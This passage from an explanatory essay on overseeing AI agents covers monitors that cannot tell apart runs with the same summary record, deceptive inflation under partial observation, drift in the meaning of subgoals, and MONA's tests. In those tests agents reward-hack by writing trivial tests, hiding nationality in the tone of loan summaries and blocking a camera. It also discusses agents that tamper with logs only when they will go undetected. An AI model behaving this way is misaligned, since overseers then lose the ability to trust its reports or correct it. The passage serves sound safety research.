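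Users' answers can also train the system to ask better questions. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller model with a penalty for every "don't care", assuming that users give this answer when a question misses what matters to them. The model's score rose from 0.527 to 0.536 with the penalty, and to 0.559 when they added rewards from an expert evaluator. The penalty provides feedback during the conversation, long before anyone sees a website, but most of the improvement came from the expert's rewards.

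Asking the user "What should happen to people who skip the income question?" could have saved the survey. The question takes a few seconds to answer, and the answer would apply to everything the agent did afterwards. But the agent's own model generates the tree of questions, and a user who has never cleaned survey data won't notice that this one is missing. Leike and colleagues saw the same danger in dividing up an evaluation, where training may push any aspect that the division leaves out in an arbitrary direction. Zhou and colleagues add that gathering preferences step by step can amplify an early misunderstanding until the system settles firmly on the wrong objective. Their questions also cover only what the finished product should do, and they leave supervising the code itself to future work. If the agent has learned its own way of cleaning data, the user can answer every question in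 the tree without finding out how the agent does it.

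## The view that learned high-level actions hide what the overseer needs

The deletion at call 180 changes whom the survey describes. Suppose 10,000 people took part in the user's survey and 3,000 of them skipped the income question. Of the 7,000 who answered it, 4,200 (60%) live in households that are coping well. Of the 3,000 who skipped it, only 600 (20%) do, so the figure for the whole sample is 48%. After deleting the 3,000 incomplete records, the agent finds that most households are coping, which is true of people willing to state their income but not of the population the user wanted to study. The error becomes harder to notice when the agent weights the remaining 7,000 people to match the country's mix of ages and regions, because the sample then looks representative even though the poorer households in each age group and region are still missing.

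People who worry about learned high-level actions argue that an overseer who works from the 40 names will miss faults like this one. Some of them, including Amodei and colleagues, also see the appeal of such actions. Other warnings come from research on human feedback, communication between artificial agents and the future of AI auditing. Together, these warnings describe five mechanisms, some of which also affect actions that people specify.

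| Mechanism | How it could cause or hide the deletion | Does it affect specified actions? |
|---|---|---|
| One label covers many executions | Deleting people and estimating their incomes both appear as "clean the data" | Yes, unless the specification fixes every step |
| A sub-policy serves its own reward | Deletion is the quickest way to leave no blanks | Yes, if people specify the name and training supplies the behavior |
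| Retraining changes what a label means | "Clean the data" fills in blanks in March and deletes people in June | Rarely, because a written procedure changes only when someone edits it |
| Training selects for usefulness alone | The agent treats refusals to answer as one more kind of troublesome record | No, because people start from their own concepts |
| Control returns only when the action ends | Nobody checks between the deletion and the end of cleaning | Yes, but people choose where the action ends |

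### One label, many executions

A high-level record lists the high-level actions in a run, with whatever short result each one returned. Write *f*(τ) for the high-level record of a trajectory τ. Take a good trajectory τ₁, in which the agent carefully estimates the missing incomes, and a bad one τ₂, in which it deletes the people. Suppose both produce the same record *r*, with "clean the data: all columns complete" in the fourth line. Let *J* be any rule that uses only the record, such as a monitor, a reward model or a person's considered opinion. Then

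*J*(*f*(τ₁)) = *J*(*r*) = *J*(*f*(τ₂))

and the two runs get the same verdict. If the rule involves chance, each verdict has the same probability for both runs.

On such pairs, a monitor's detection rate therefore equals its false alarm rate. A monitor that flags 90% of the bad runs also flags 90% of the good ones. Neither a more capable monitor nor a larger panel of reviewers can do better. Someone who knows that one in ten cleaning runs deletes something can decide whether to trust cleaning in general, but can't tell which run went wrong.

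The proof also covers specified actions, since a statistics office that writes "deal with missing answers appropriately" allows both trajectories. It doesn't show how often good and bad runs share a record, and a richer record separates more of them. If the cleaning step also had to return the number of people before and after, counts of 10,000 and 7,000 would reveal the deletion, but the counts wouldn't reveal it if an agent kept all 10,000 people and filled in the 3,000 missing incomes with the average of the rest.

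Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when feedback on a partial view trains an agent. In their model the agent sees everything, while the person sees only some observations and has to guess what happened behind them. The score that training then tries to raise is

score of a run = sum over possible runs of (probability the person gives that run) × (its true value)

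where the possible runs are those that could have produced what the person saw.

In an invented example, a complete survey file is worth 10 to the user if the agent estimated the missing incomes and 0 if it deleted the people whose incomes were missing. The user believes that nine in ten complete files come from estimating, so the user scores every complete file at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. Estimating is difficult, and one time in five it leaves visible blanks, which the user correctly scores at 4. An agent that always estimates therefore gets an average score of 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.0, while an agent that always deletes gets 9. The true average values are 8.8 for estimating and 0 for deleting, so training on the user's scores teaches the agent to delete.

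Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The agent scores higher than the best policy would, and the person overestimates it more than they would overestimate that policy. The opposite failure is overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to avoid being underrated, for instance by producing long logs that nobody wants. Lang and colleagues prove that if the state fully determines what a person sees, and training on that person's feedback produces a suboptimal policy, that policy shows at least one of these failures. In their simplest example, an agent installing software can redirect error messages away from the log. If a person who sees no message usually assumes that the agent never attempted the installation, training teaches the agent to hide its failures.

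A learning method that corrects for the person's beliefs may still be unable to tell which action is better. Even if it knows the user's 90% figure exactly, it can learn from complete files only that 0.9 × (value of estimating) + 0.1 × (value of deleting) = 9. Values of 10 and 0 satisfy this, but so do values of 8 and 18, which would make deletion the better choice. In four small tests by Lang and colleagues, a method that accounted for the person's beliefs found the best policy three times, and ordinary training never did. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because their theory predicted that the feedback would not be enough to determine the answer.

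### Keeping every call on record

An overseer can check more than the high-level record, because the software around the model can save all 2,000 calls. Anyone who opens the trajectory at call 180 will find the deletion. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute about how auditing, monitoring and investigating AI systems may become harder. In a summary from May 2026, Taylor advises developers to keep logs good enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behavior.

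If such a log includes what each script did, and not only that it ran, the same-record proof no longer applies to a reader of the full trajectory. But the log also undoes the saving in effort that made high-level actions attractive, because somebody now has to find one call among 2,000.

An overseer also can't tell from a log of calls why the agent made them. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, imagines two coding agents that report, in the same words, that they resolved a conflict between two versions of a file by keeping the newer one. One agent is giving a true account, while the other is using a phrase that happens to prevent further questions. Lumbroso proposes that agents should state, for every consequential choice, the condition under which they would have chosen differently. For example, an agent might say that it kept the newer version because the older one still referred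 to something the developers had removed.

In the survey example, the agent's note might be "I deleted incomplete records because they made up less than 1% of the sample." A reviewer can check that figure and find that it is really 30%. They can also rerun the cleaning step on a file with more missing answers and see whether the agent stops deleting. An agent may invent a condition, but these tests can expose that, whereas "cleaned the data" gives a reviewer nothing to test. Lumbroso supports the proposal mainly with episodes from his own work, which he presents as illustrations, so there is little evidence yet of how well it would work for other people or on a run with thousands of choices.

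### The informed oversight problem

A user who reads call 180 may still approve it, because analysts often drop incomplete rows and the command is one ordinary line of code. But the agent may have learned from many earlier surveys that people who skip the income question tend to be poor, and that users like the tidier findings they get when these people are left out. To reward good decisions reliably, an overseer needs to know whatever the agent knows that bears on the decision. AI safety researchers call the difficulty of achieving this the informed oversight problem. For example, someone who wants an agent to paint original pictures can't tell an original from a copy without knowing which paintings the agent drew on.

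*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a model predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, and a planning program searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model has to account for the tampering to predict the footage correctly, but a person watching the footage sees only happy people.

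The simplest remedy is for the overseer to reject any action they don't understand. This makes the agent much less useful, because some actions work well for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a competitor who accepts those actions will have a more capable agent. The rule is also unclear, since every action has some consequences that the overseer foresees and others that nobody does. A more modest aim is for the overseer to learn the facts the agent relies on, without having to understand how every part of the model works.

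Single tool calls have this problem too, but high-level actions make it larger because each judgement now covers about 50 calls and everything the agent knew when it made them. The same problem arises inside the agent, because the high-level policy has to judge its sub-policies by what they return. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) suggests treating the levels as separate agents and making the lower ones more transparent to the higher ones. An experiment might begin by learning which features a sub-agent should report, but features chosen because they help the high-level policy may be useless to a person. ARCHES also warns that an organisation might have a readable system and assign too few people to read it, perhaps to work faster or to avoid accountability. The transparency research would then mainly make AI systems more capable.

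### A sub-policy serves its own reward

Amodei and colleagues warned in a footnote that sub-agents might pursue their own reward, and compared this to a person's worry that the top-level agent won't serve the person's real goals. A hierarchy therefore has at least two places where the reward can differ from what someone wanted, and the user in the example doesn't see either of them.

Suppose the cleaning sub-policy receives a reward of 1 for a file with no blanks and loses 0.01 for each call. Estimating the 3,000 missing incomes properly takes 30 calls, for a total reward of at most 0.70, while deleting those people's records takes one call and yields 0.99. Either way, the high-level policy gets the clean file it selected for, so only a bad verdict in the morning would lead it to choose differently next time.

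Stating the subgoal in ordinary language doesn't close this gap. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a 2019 method, Hierarchical Abstraction with Language, in which the high-level policy gives subgoals in words. The low-level policy learns from a function that checks whether its behavior meets the subgoal, and the method assumes this function is already available. The subgoal "Leave no blanks in the income column" is easy to read and check, but an agent can meet it by deleting the rows with blanks.

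*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that in hierarchical methods, a safe high-level option doesn't guarantee safe execution at the lower level. It adds that when the result is bad, it is difficult to tell whether the high-level policy chose the wrong goal or the sub-policy failed to reach a good one.

How much a specification protects depends on how much it covers. If the statistics office writes the cleaning code itself, there is no sub-policy to exploit the test for blanks, but if it writes only the action's name and the test, training supplies the rest, and the resulting sub-policy could exploit the test.

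### Plain words whose meaning changes

Supporters of high-level actions reply that developers can require an agent to state each subgoal in plain language. *Discovering Temporal Structure* gives the example of a robot whose joint forces mean little to an observer. People can still follow steps such as "reach the stairs" and "descend to the first floor" and correct the robot when it chooses badly. The overview acknowledges that not every hierarchical method produces behavior people can interpret.

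Training can also change what plain words mean to the agent. Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, studied pairs of agents in which an instructor writes a subgoal and an executor carries it out. Their simplest case is a game with two buttons. The instructor sees a triangle or a square and sends either "push red" or "push blue", and the executor then pushes a button. Both earn a reward if the button is the right one for the shape, whatever the message was. Let *i* be the probability that the instructor sends the message that is correct in ordinary English, and *e* the probability that the executor does what a message means in ordinary English. The probability of success is

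*P* = *i* × *e* + (1 − *i*) × (1 − *e*)

The second term exists because two errors cancel. If the instructor says "push blue" when red is correct, and the executor responds to "push blue" by pushing red, both get the reward. Training therefore raises *e* when *i* is above one half and lowers it when *i* is below, and *e* affects *i* in the same way. Jacob and colleagues prove that if *i* + *e* starts below 1, training drives *e* to zero.

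For example, suppose an executor follows the ordinary meaning 60% of the time and an instructor uses it 30% of the time. They succeed in 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 46% of games. Because 0.3 + 0.6 is less than 1, they end up succeeding every time, with "push red" always meaning blue, and anyone who follows only the reward sees steady improvement.

Jacob and colleagues found a weaker form of this in a strategy game where the agents build and command an army. The instructor chose among the 500 most common instructions that human players had written, so its messages stayed in normal English. Training the instructor and executor together on wins and losses raised their win rate from 30% to 66%, but afterwards the executor sometimes built a different unit from the one the instruction named. Jacob and colleagues suggest this happened because spearmen are slightly stronger than swordmen in this game,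 so an executor that misreads "swordman" as "spearman" wins more often.

They reduced the drift by making one executor serve several instructors, each playing under different rules. In the two-button game, this removes the drift if the executor starts out following the ordinary meaning more than half the time and the instructors start out alike. In the strategy game, they summed the executor's probability of building the wrong unit over each kind of unit named. The total was 2.98 after ordinary joint training and 1.98 with several instructors. Both figures include mistakes as well as changes of meaning, but even the better executor often built a different unit from the one named.

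*Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on how artificial agents learn to communicate, describes pragmatic drift, in which two agents adapt to each other until a person interprets a message differently from how the speaking agent expects its partner to. A check on grammar or vocabulary wouldn't find this. In the survey example, "clean the data" might fill in blanks when the user first inspects it in March. Retraining on users' approval then shifts it towards deletion because that makes the reports look tidier. In June the user reads the same 40 names and relies on the March inspection, which no longer applies.

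Developers can prevent the two levels from adapting to each other by freezing the lower one. In *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (2023), the low-level agent learned from instructions that people had written and then stayed fixed while the high-level agent trained. The high-level agent could use only commands that the low-level agent already understood, and people could understand them too. However, a frozen agent can't learn from the task, and Jacob and colleagues note that an executor trained only on human examples is limited by their quality. Freezing also preserves any existing fault. A sub-policy that deletes people from a dataset when told to clean the data will keep doing so under the same readable name.

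A readable name may make people less careful. Lumbroso cites Bansal and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. According to Lumbroso, later work by Kim and colleagues found that people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones when they had a source to check or could notice an inconsistency. Both "clean the data" and "clean the data: 10,000 people in, 7,000 out" are readable, but the second is a much better entry by that standard because it gives the overseer numbers to check.

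### Actions that match no human category

Training keeps a learned high-level action if it raises the return, whether or not the action matches a human concept. The survey agent might, for example, learn to group all records that cause trouble in later steps. The group would include people who skipped the income question, dates in unusual formats, duplicates and households with 14 members. This grouping is useful to the agent because removing all of these records lets the other 39 high-level actions run smoothly. A statistician would separate refusals, typing errors and unusual households because each affects estimates for the population differently, but the nearest English name for the agent's action is still "clean the data".

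*Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016) describes an early experiment that produced concepts of this kind. One agent had to tell another which image it meant, using symbols that had no meaning at the start. The agents learned to do this after about 16,000 training examples. When they had only two symbols, they used them to compare the numbers that represented each image, rather than to name visible properties such as "red" or "cat". For example, a symbol could mean that the third number was larger for one image than for the other.

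Those agents had never learned a human language, whereas today's agents learn from large amounts of human text before being trained on tasks. Supporters can reasonably expect such a model to divide data cleaning into roughly the steps a human analyst would use, since its training text includes many descriptions of them. But early training on language doesn't guarantee that an agent will keep using it as people do. Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, found that agents first trained to produce natural language could drift far from it when rewarded only for success at a task. The agents communicated best when training also rewarded likely English sentences and tied their messages to images. Both additions require someone to decide in advance which human meanings to preserve. It is also uncertain how much this result, which comes from translation models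 in 2019, applies to current agents.

The experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how far AI systems will develop non-human concepts and how much this would matter. Taylor recommends measuring whether a model's concepts change during reinforcement learning, and whether tools that examine its internal activations become harder to build afterwards. The worst case for overseers would be an agent whose concepts change while its vocabulary stays the same. Lang and colleagues suggest letting people question an agent about what matters to them, but note that this would require translating its answers from the model's concepts into human ones. If a user asks "Did you remove anyone who refused to answer?", an agent that doesn't distinguish refusals from other troublesome records may have no accurate short answer.

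Human-like concepts wouldn't be enough to protect the survey either. Dropping incomplete rows is a common human habit, so an agent could learn it from human text, describe it accurately and still spoil the analysis.

### Fewer points at which to step in

An overseer who can intervene before any tool call gets a chance about every 14 seconds. If the overseer has to wait for a high-level action to end, the chances are 12 minutes apart. In the example, suppose cleaning takes up calls 151 to 200. The agent deletes the 3,000 people's records at call 180, and the overseer can't intervene until after call 200, almost five minutes later. The delay hardly matters if the original file still exists. But if the agent overwrites that file at call 185, a check after call 200 is too late to prevent the loss.

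Amodei and colleagues suggest that an agent trying unfamiliar behavior could do more harm by following one strategy over a long period than by making random moves, because a consistent bad policy can be more insidious. They also note that an agent may act too often or too fast for people to approve each risky step, and that it needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

When options are learned, training may also determine when they return control. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents which learn their own options often end up with several that do almost the same thing. It lists a deliberation cost, a penalty for switching between options, as one remedy. This penalty encourages longer options, so it can move the overseer's opportunities further apart even as it helps the agent learn.

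In the option model, an option can be interrupted halfway, and the software around an agent can pause before any call. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that safety filters have to act on primitive actions. In the survey, a filter could hold back any call that removes more than 1% of the sample until the user approves it. Amodei and colleagues describe a similar safeguard for a robot helicopter, which switches to a fixed collision-avoidance routine when it gets too close to the ground. They say such rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. A filter on deletions would catch call 180, but it wouldn't stop an agent from replacing 3,000 missing incomes with the average.

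Interrupting an option can also leave the work in a state that no other option was designed for. A half-cleaned file may lie outside the initiation set of "weight the sample", so the agent can't move on, and the overseer has to let the cleaning continue, undo it or finish it by hand. People who specify an action can avoid this by ending it where a check is most useful. For example, they could split "clean the data" into one action that lists the records the agent proposes to remove and another that removes them, so that the user could object before the second action began.

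## The view that feedback should judge each step and not the late outcome

If a user can object to a deletion before it happens, the agent gets a judgement at call 180 instead of the next morning. Some researchers think training should rely on such judgements and stop rewarding early actions for much later results. They consider the size of the agent's actions secondary. Their main concern is that if training rewards call 180 for a result hours later, the agent can learn any behaviour that leaves the user pleased, including behaviour nobody would have approved at the time.

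### Estimating a result before it arrives

In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents, which take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly, so the rating doesn't have to wait for the outcome. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it in *MONA*.

The argument starts with tasks whose results come too late for the agent to learn from. An agent that helps with basic science may contribute to a cancer treatment 40 years later, which is too long to wait to score a decision. Someone has to estimate the decision's long-run value now, by predicting what it will lead to and judging how good that would be. In the survey example, an overseer who sees that the agent is about to delete 3,000 people from the data would predict how this would affect the findings about household income and score the decision accordingly.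 The drawback is that the overseer's ability to predict consequences limits how well the agent learns to plan.

These estimates are noisy. Suppose an overseer rates the whole analysis out of 100, once assuming that the agent deletes the records and once assuming that it estimates the missing incomes. If each rating can be off by 20 points and the true difference is five, the ratings are a poor guide to which choice is better. Asking the overseer to compare the two choices directly is more reliable, because most of the uncertainty about the rest of the analysis affects both equally.

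Sparse reward causes a separate difficulty, since an untrained agent may never do anything worth approving. For example, almost every possible string of characters is useless as an email, so the agent gets the same low score for nearly everything it tries. Developers usually give partial credit for steps in the right direction. This is safer if training phases out the partial credit, because an agent that keeps pursuing it ends up doing so at the expense of the real goal. Careful judgement also takes a lot of effort. If judging an action takes ten times as much effort as taking it, the overseer has to judge fewer than one action in ten to spend less effort on judging than the agent spends on acting, and the learning method must generalise to the rest.

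### How MONA works

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. After each step, the agent receives an immediate reward, *r*ᴵ, for what the step has already achieved, and an approval reward, *r*ᴬ, for how much the overseer expects the step to help later. Training then makes the step more or less likely according to those two numbers alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with the whole return from that point on, whereas MONA credits step *i* with only

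*r*ᴵᵢ + *r*ᴬᵢ

The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because it ignores everything after the current step. All of the foresight comes from the overseer's approval.

An example with invented scores illustrates the difference, ignoring discounting and the rest of the run. The overseer slightly prefers estimating incomes to deleting people from the data, while the user, who sees only the finished report, prefers the tidier report that follows the deletion.

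| Choice at call 180 | Overseer's score at the time | User's score in the morning | Credit in ordinary training | Credit in MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the people | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| Estimate their incomes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

Trained on the same scores, one agent learns to delete and the other to estimate. The overseer needs only a mild preference for estimating, and doesn't have to foresee the false finding or ever learn of it. The user's verdict still counts under MONA, but only towards the last step of the night.

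Step feedback alone would not have prevented the deletion. The ordinary agent in the table also received a score for call 180, and training added the morning's score to it. Many developers who use process supervision, which rewards the individual steps of a solution, train this way. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these developers' agents learn to follow a process that looks good and also leads to a high final score, which can include strategies that nobody recognises as harmful. MONA therefore changes both what the overseer judges and how far back training credits each reward.

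MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which the high return requires at least two steps and no single step is enough. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive for such plans. In their framework, an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of cause and effect runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in training. In ordinary training, one such chain runs from the deletion through the altered file and the false finding to the user's approval. In MONA, the chain stops at the overseer's approval of call 180, because later rewards no longer count towards that call. The agent still has an incentive to influence that approval, and it can also acquire habits that training didn't reward, which the proof doesn't cover.

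### Three tests

Farquhar and colleagues built three small environments in which ordinary training leads to reward hacking that researchers can easily detect. Both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether training credited earlier steps with later rewards.

In the coding environment, an agent based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash reads a programming problem, writes ten test cases and then writes a program. Another language model scores whether the tests are valid and correct, but not whether they cover the whole problem. The program's score depends mainly on how many of the agent's own tests it passes. In ten training runs, ordinary agents learned to write correct but trivial tests, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. These agents scored high in training but did badly on tests that the researchers had held back. MONA agents scored lower in training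 but did better on the held-back tests. Gemini was already so good at these problems that the researchers had to tell it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They think this instruction may have affected what it tried.

In the lending environment, the agent summarises a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. A monitor penalises summaries that reveal the applicant's nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicts the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicts it 70% of the time. A correct decision earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Over five runs, MONA agents reached about that level and ordinary agents exceeded it, although both kinds rarely triggered the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the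 applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply. These agents had learned to signal nationality through the tone of their summaries. For example, the summary of a Welsh teacher's finances was favourable, while the summary for an English teacher with identical figures emphasised how little money was left each year.

The agents may have hidden this information for a reason other than the monitor's penalty. The team later found that it had reversed the penalty's sign in one version, rewarding agents for mentioning nationality, and the results were almost the same. Earlier safety training had probably made the model reluctant to mention nationality in a lending decision.

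The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid with a hole and two boxes. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step that doesn't push one in. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so the agent is meant to push in only one. But an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can then push both into the hole. Agents that planned many steps ahead learned to do this, and MONA agents did not. A MONA agent that started out always blocking the camera also learned to stop, so the method can remove the behavior as well as keep an agent from trying it.

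In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated rates from data the original team released for neural-network agents. Ordinary training ended with reward hacking in 91.5% of games and the intended behavior in 7.7%. With MONA, the rates were 0% and 99.9%. Heath did not train these agents again, so the figures only confirm what the released data contain. In the original experiment, one of the three ordinary runs never learned to hack.

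The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a computed solution to the intended task, so the overseer already knew the right answer. Heath instead used simple classifiers to estimate, at each step, the probability that the agent was behaving as intended and the probability that it was hacking, and set the approval to the difference between them. The best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of games. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each setting once. An agent that rarely completes the task also has little chance to hack it, so the result doesn't show whether approval from an imperfect model would stop a competent agent from hacking.

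### What the overseer may look at

Approval loses its protective effect when it depends on what actually happens next. In the lending environment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the loan decision, then used the result as approval for the summary. The agent had no future reward of its own to prepare for, but it still learned to slant its summaries by nationality because the slant influenced the fixed copy's decisions.

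They list six ways to construct approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| How the overseer sets the approval | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Predict how they would finish the task themselves, and ask whether the step helps | Good plans that the overseer could not carry out get low scores |
| Predict how useful the step will be if the agent continues | The prediction may be wrong |
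| Ask a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | The forecaster may foresee a high score without mentioning that it comes from cheating |
| Finish the task themselves and score the result | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Let the agent finish in a simulator and score the result | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| Let the agent finish in reality and score the result | This recreates ordinary training |

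The main experiments with language models used the second method. The order is mostly a prediction, and Heath's small trials have only begun to test it.

In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah allow the overseer to ask the agent for an explanation, or even to spend thousands of hours researching an action's likely effects. In the comments, the team also recommends showing the overseer the immediate result of each step when an agent operates a computer. The overseer can then mark down a click that opens the wrong page, and a single click gives the agent little time to arrange a deception.

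Late results can also influence approval through the reviewer's experience. People often approve an action because similar actions worked well before. A reviewer who has noticed that users like the reports that follow deletions may start to approve deletions at call 180 without knowing why users like those reports, so the late outcome still affects the reward for the early step.

### Whether the overseer can see far enough

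Critics of myopic training say it leaves the hardest part of the job to people. Suppose an agent emails a possible client. In ordinary training, the overseer can wait for the reply before giving any reward, and the algorithm then credits the email. With MONA, the overseer has to judge the email before anyone has answered it.

Defenders reply that when an action's effects lie too far ahead to observe, someone must predict them, and people can trust their own predictions more than those of the agent they are training. They add that people are often better at approving actions than at designing rewards. For example, an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. A person judging each move would have objected to the circling.

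Some defenders would also let the overseer watch a whole run and then approve or disapprove of each action separately. This makes judging easier, but if a series of actions has misled the overseer about the final result, the overseer will approve all of them, and the agent will learn the series just as it would have from a late reward. The user who admires the morning's chart and then goes back to grade the 2,000 calls faces this problem.

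MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognise as good. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled the best human players, who later judged it brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would be unlikely to teach such a move. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Paul Christiano on how OpenAI is developing real solutions*, Christiano describes an AI system that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with physics that nobody can follow. An overseer who approves only what they understand would have to reject the design.

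This loss is limited if the approval for each step equals the return that an expert would go on to earn from the resulting situation. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which perfectly optimizes MONA's reward then does at least as well as that expert. The agent can always copy the expert's action, and it chooses a different one only if the expert would value that action more highly. It can also work much faster than the expert, and judging a plan is often easier than inventing one. In 2025 the team nevertheless advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still notice and correct reward hacking in them. They designed it for much more capable systems, where a hidden failure would be worse than a missed opportunity.

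### Winning approval dishonestly

An agent can earn approval for a single bad step that looks good. In the coding environment, some agents wrote programs that listed each test and returned the expected answer, which requires no preparation in the earlier step. The researchers suppressed this by penalising long programs. In Daniel Filan's podcast episode *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Lindner, one of the researchers, argues that single-step cheating is easier to detect and fix because an agent has fewer ways to trick people in one step than in ten.

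Filan also asked why MONA agents didn't write trivial tests anyway, since a trivial test can be correct. Lindner answered that the language model scoring the tests probably gave thorough ones a little extra credit, although its instructions mentioned only validity and correctness. If trivial and thorough tests had earned the same score, MONA would not have favored either, and the agent would have followed its existing tendencies. Lindner thinks a judge with a vague preference for thorough work is a fair model of a person.

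In the survey example, MONA teaches the agent to estimate incomes only if the overseer rates deletion below estimation when it happens. An overseer who considers both normal practice might score each 0.5, and an agent that already tended to delete would keep doing so. An overseer who prefers deletion because it is quicker would teach the agent to delete. MONA stops a pleased user from reinforcing the deletion, but it can't make up for an overseer's lack of statistical knowledge.

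Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, argues that a mistaken forecast can do the same damage as a mistaken reward. In Ngo's example, as Filan retells it, an AI system is writing a book that will turn out to be propaganda for AI. A person reads the first paragraph, imagines the finished book, expects it to sell well and approves. If the person makes the same error at every paragraph, the system learns to write the whole book, even though no later reward was used to train the earlier steps. Defenders of approval feedback find this less worrying, because many separate judgements would have to favour the same harmful plan. But the judgements aren't independent if they all rely on one person's forecast of the outcome.

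Training an agent on short-term rewards also doesn't guarantee that it will plan only for the short term. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent might have goals other than its reward and might take a step that commits it to pursuing them later. MONA wouldn't reward that step for its later results, but agents that perform well in other respects might also tend to take such steps. The lending and coding tests had only two steps each, so they were unlikely to reveal such long-term planning.

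### Pressure towards longer horizons

Even if step feedback is safer, developers may not keep using it. Some researchers doubt that developers will be strongly tempted to train on distant outcomes. They argue that the world is hard to predict, so great skill at long-range planning brings only modest gains, and that agents with short-term goals can do most of the useful work. Others reply that developers who don't want a long-range planner could still lengthen the horizon to fix flaws in short-term measures.

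Suppose a company trains an agent to write software. Its engineers can read the code and approve or reject it, or they can run it and see whether customers are satisfied. Running the code is very informative, especially when the agent writes better code than its reviewers can assess, so a company that doesn't do this will probably fall behind. But rewarding the visible result also rewards the agent for hiding errors, altering logs or deleting complaints. Months later, the company talks to its customers directly, learns what happened, labels the runs in which the agent did this as failures, and trains on them.

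Penalising every discovered case of tampering removes agents that tamper carelessly. Some of the remaining agents have stopped tampering, while others tamper only when nobody will find out later. To judge whether anyone will find out, an agent has to consider events months ahead, although the company only wanted working code this week. If 95% of candidate agents tamper whenever it helps them in the short term, and 5% hold back because they are pursuing some longer-term goal, this training favours the 5%.

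The survey agent could develop in the same way. If a census in June contradicts the analysis from March, the company may penalise the March run. The next agent might learn to estimate missing incomes, or to delete people only from surveys that no census will check. Each such repair also delays feedback further, in this case from one morning to three months.

Sceptics answer that the argument assumes companies will ignore a danger they have already been warned about. An agent that falsifies its results harms its employer first, much as a dishonest accountant would, so the employer has good reason to look for the cause instead of training the symptom away. Supporters reply that retraining is cheap and stops the visible failures, and that the remaining harm may fall on other people, as it does when doctors overprescribe antibiotics. Both sides argue mainly from such analogies, and the disagreement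 depends largely on who would be harmed by the failures that nobody notices.

A company can also learn from a mistake it discovers late without rewarding the agent for late outcomes. In June, it could tell its reviewers that deleting incomplete records biased the March survey, and ask them to mark down such deletions as they occur. This keeps the agent's horizon short, but it works only when someone can trace the false finding back to call 180.

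### How large a step may be

If each tool call in an eight-hour run is a step, the overseer has to give 2,000 approvals, which would take more than 33 hours at one minute each. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step as large as they can accurately evaluate, but safely smaller than one in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. They add that the second requirement may be a severe constraint for very capable agents, and nobody knows how severe.

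In the discussion of their post, the team suggests that a single click is too small a step for an agent that operates a computer, and that one step might cover perhaps 100 such actions. For the survey agent, a step of that size would include all 50 calls of "clean the data" and more. The deletion at call 180 and the overwriting of the original file at call 185 would belong to the same step, so MONA would no longer prevent training from rewarding the deletion for increasing the reward from the overwriting.

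In Camera Dropbox, how far ahead the agent can safely plan depends on how many steps the hack takes. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues made the boxes partly transparent, so that the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the further ahead it could plan without learning to cheat. The researchers knew what cheating looked like in that grid and could count its steps, but designers of a real agent have to guess the length of the shortest hack.

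When the step is a whole high-level action, a single score for the finished file is still outcome feedback for the 50 calls inside that action, just on a smaller scale. An overseer who sees only the action's name and brief result would also give the same approval whether the agent used deletion or estimation, so judging the step properly still requires examining the calls.

A limit of one high-level action does not fix how far ahead the agent can plan if training decides where the action ends. If the action grows from 50 calls to 500, the agent can plan across ten times as many calls with no change in the official horizon. Training may also reward this growth, because an action that begins with the deletion and ends with the finished report brings the user's approval inside a single step, where MONA counts it in full. Developers can prevent this by setting the action boundaries themselves.

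## How much rare feedback can teach an agent

Most overseers don't have time to approve every tool call. They might carefully grade only one run in 20. Whether this is enough depends largely on how training handles the 19 ungraded runs.

### Learning from ungraded runs

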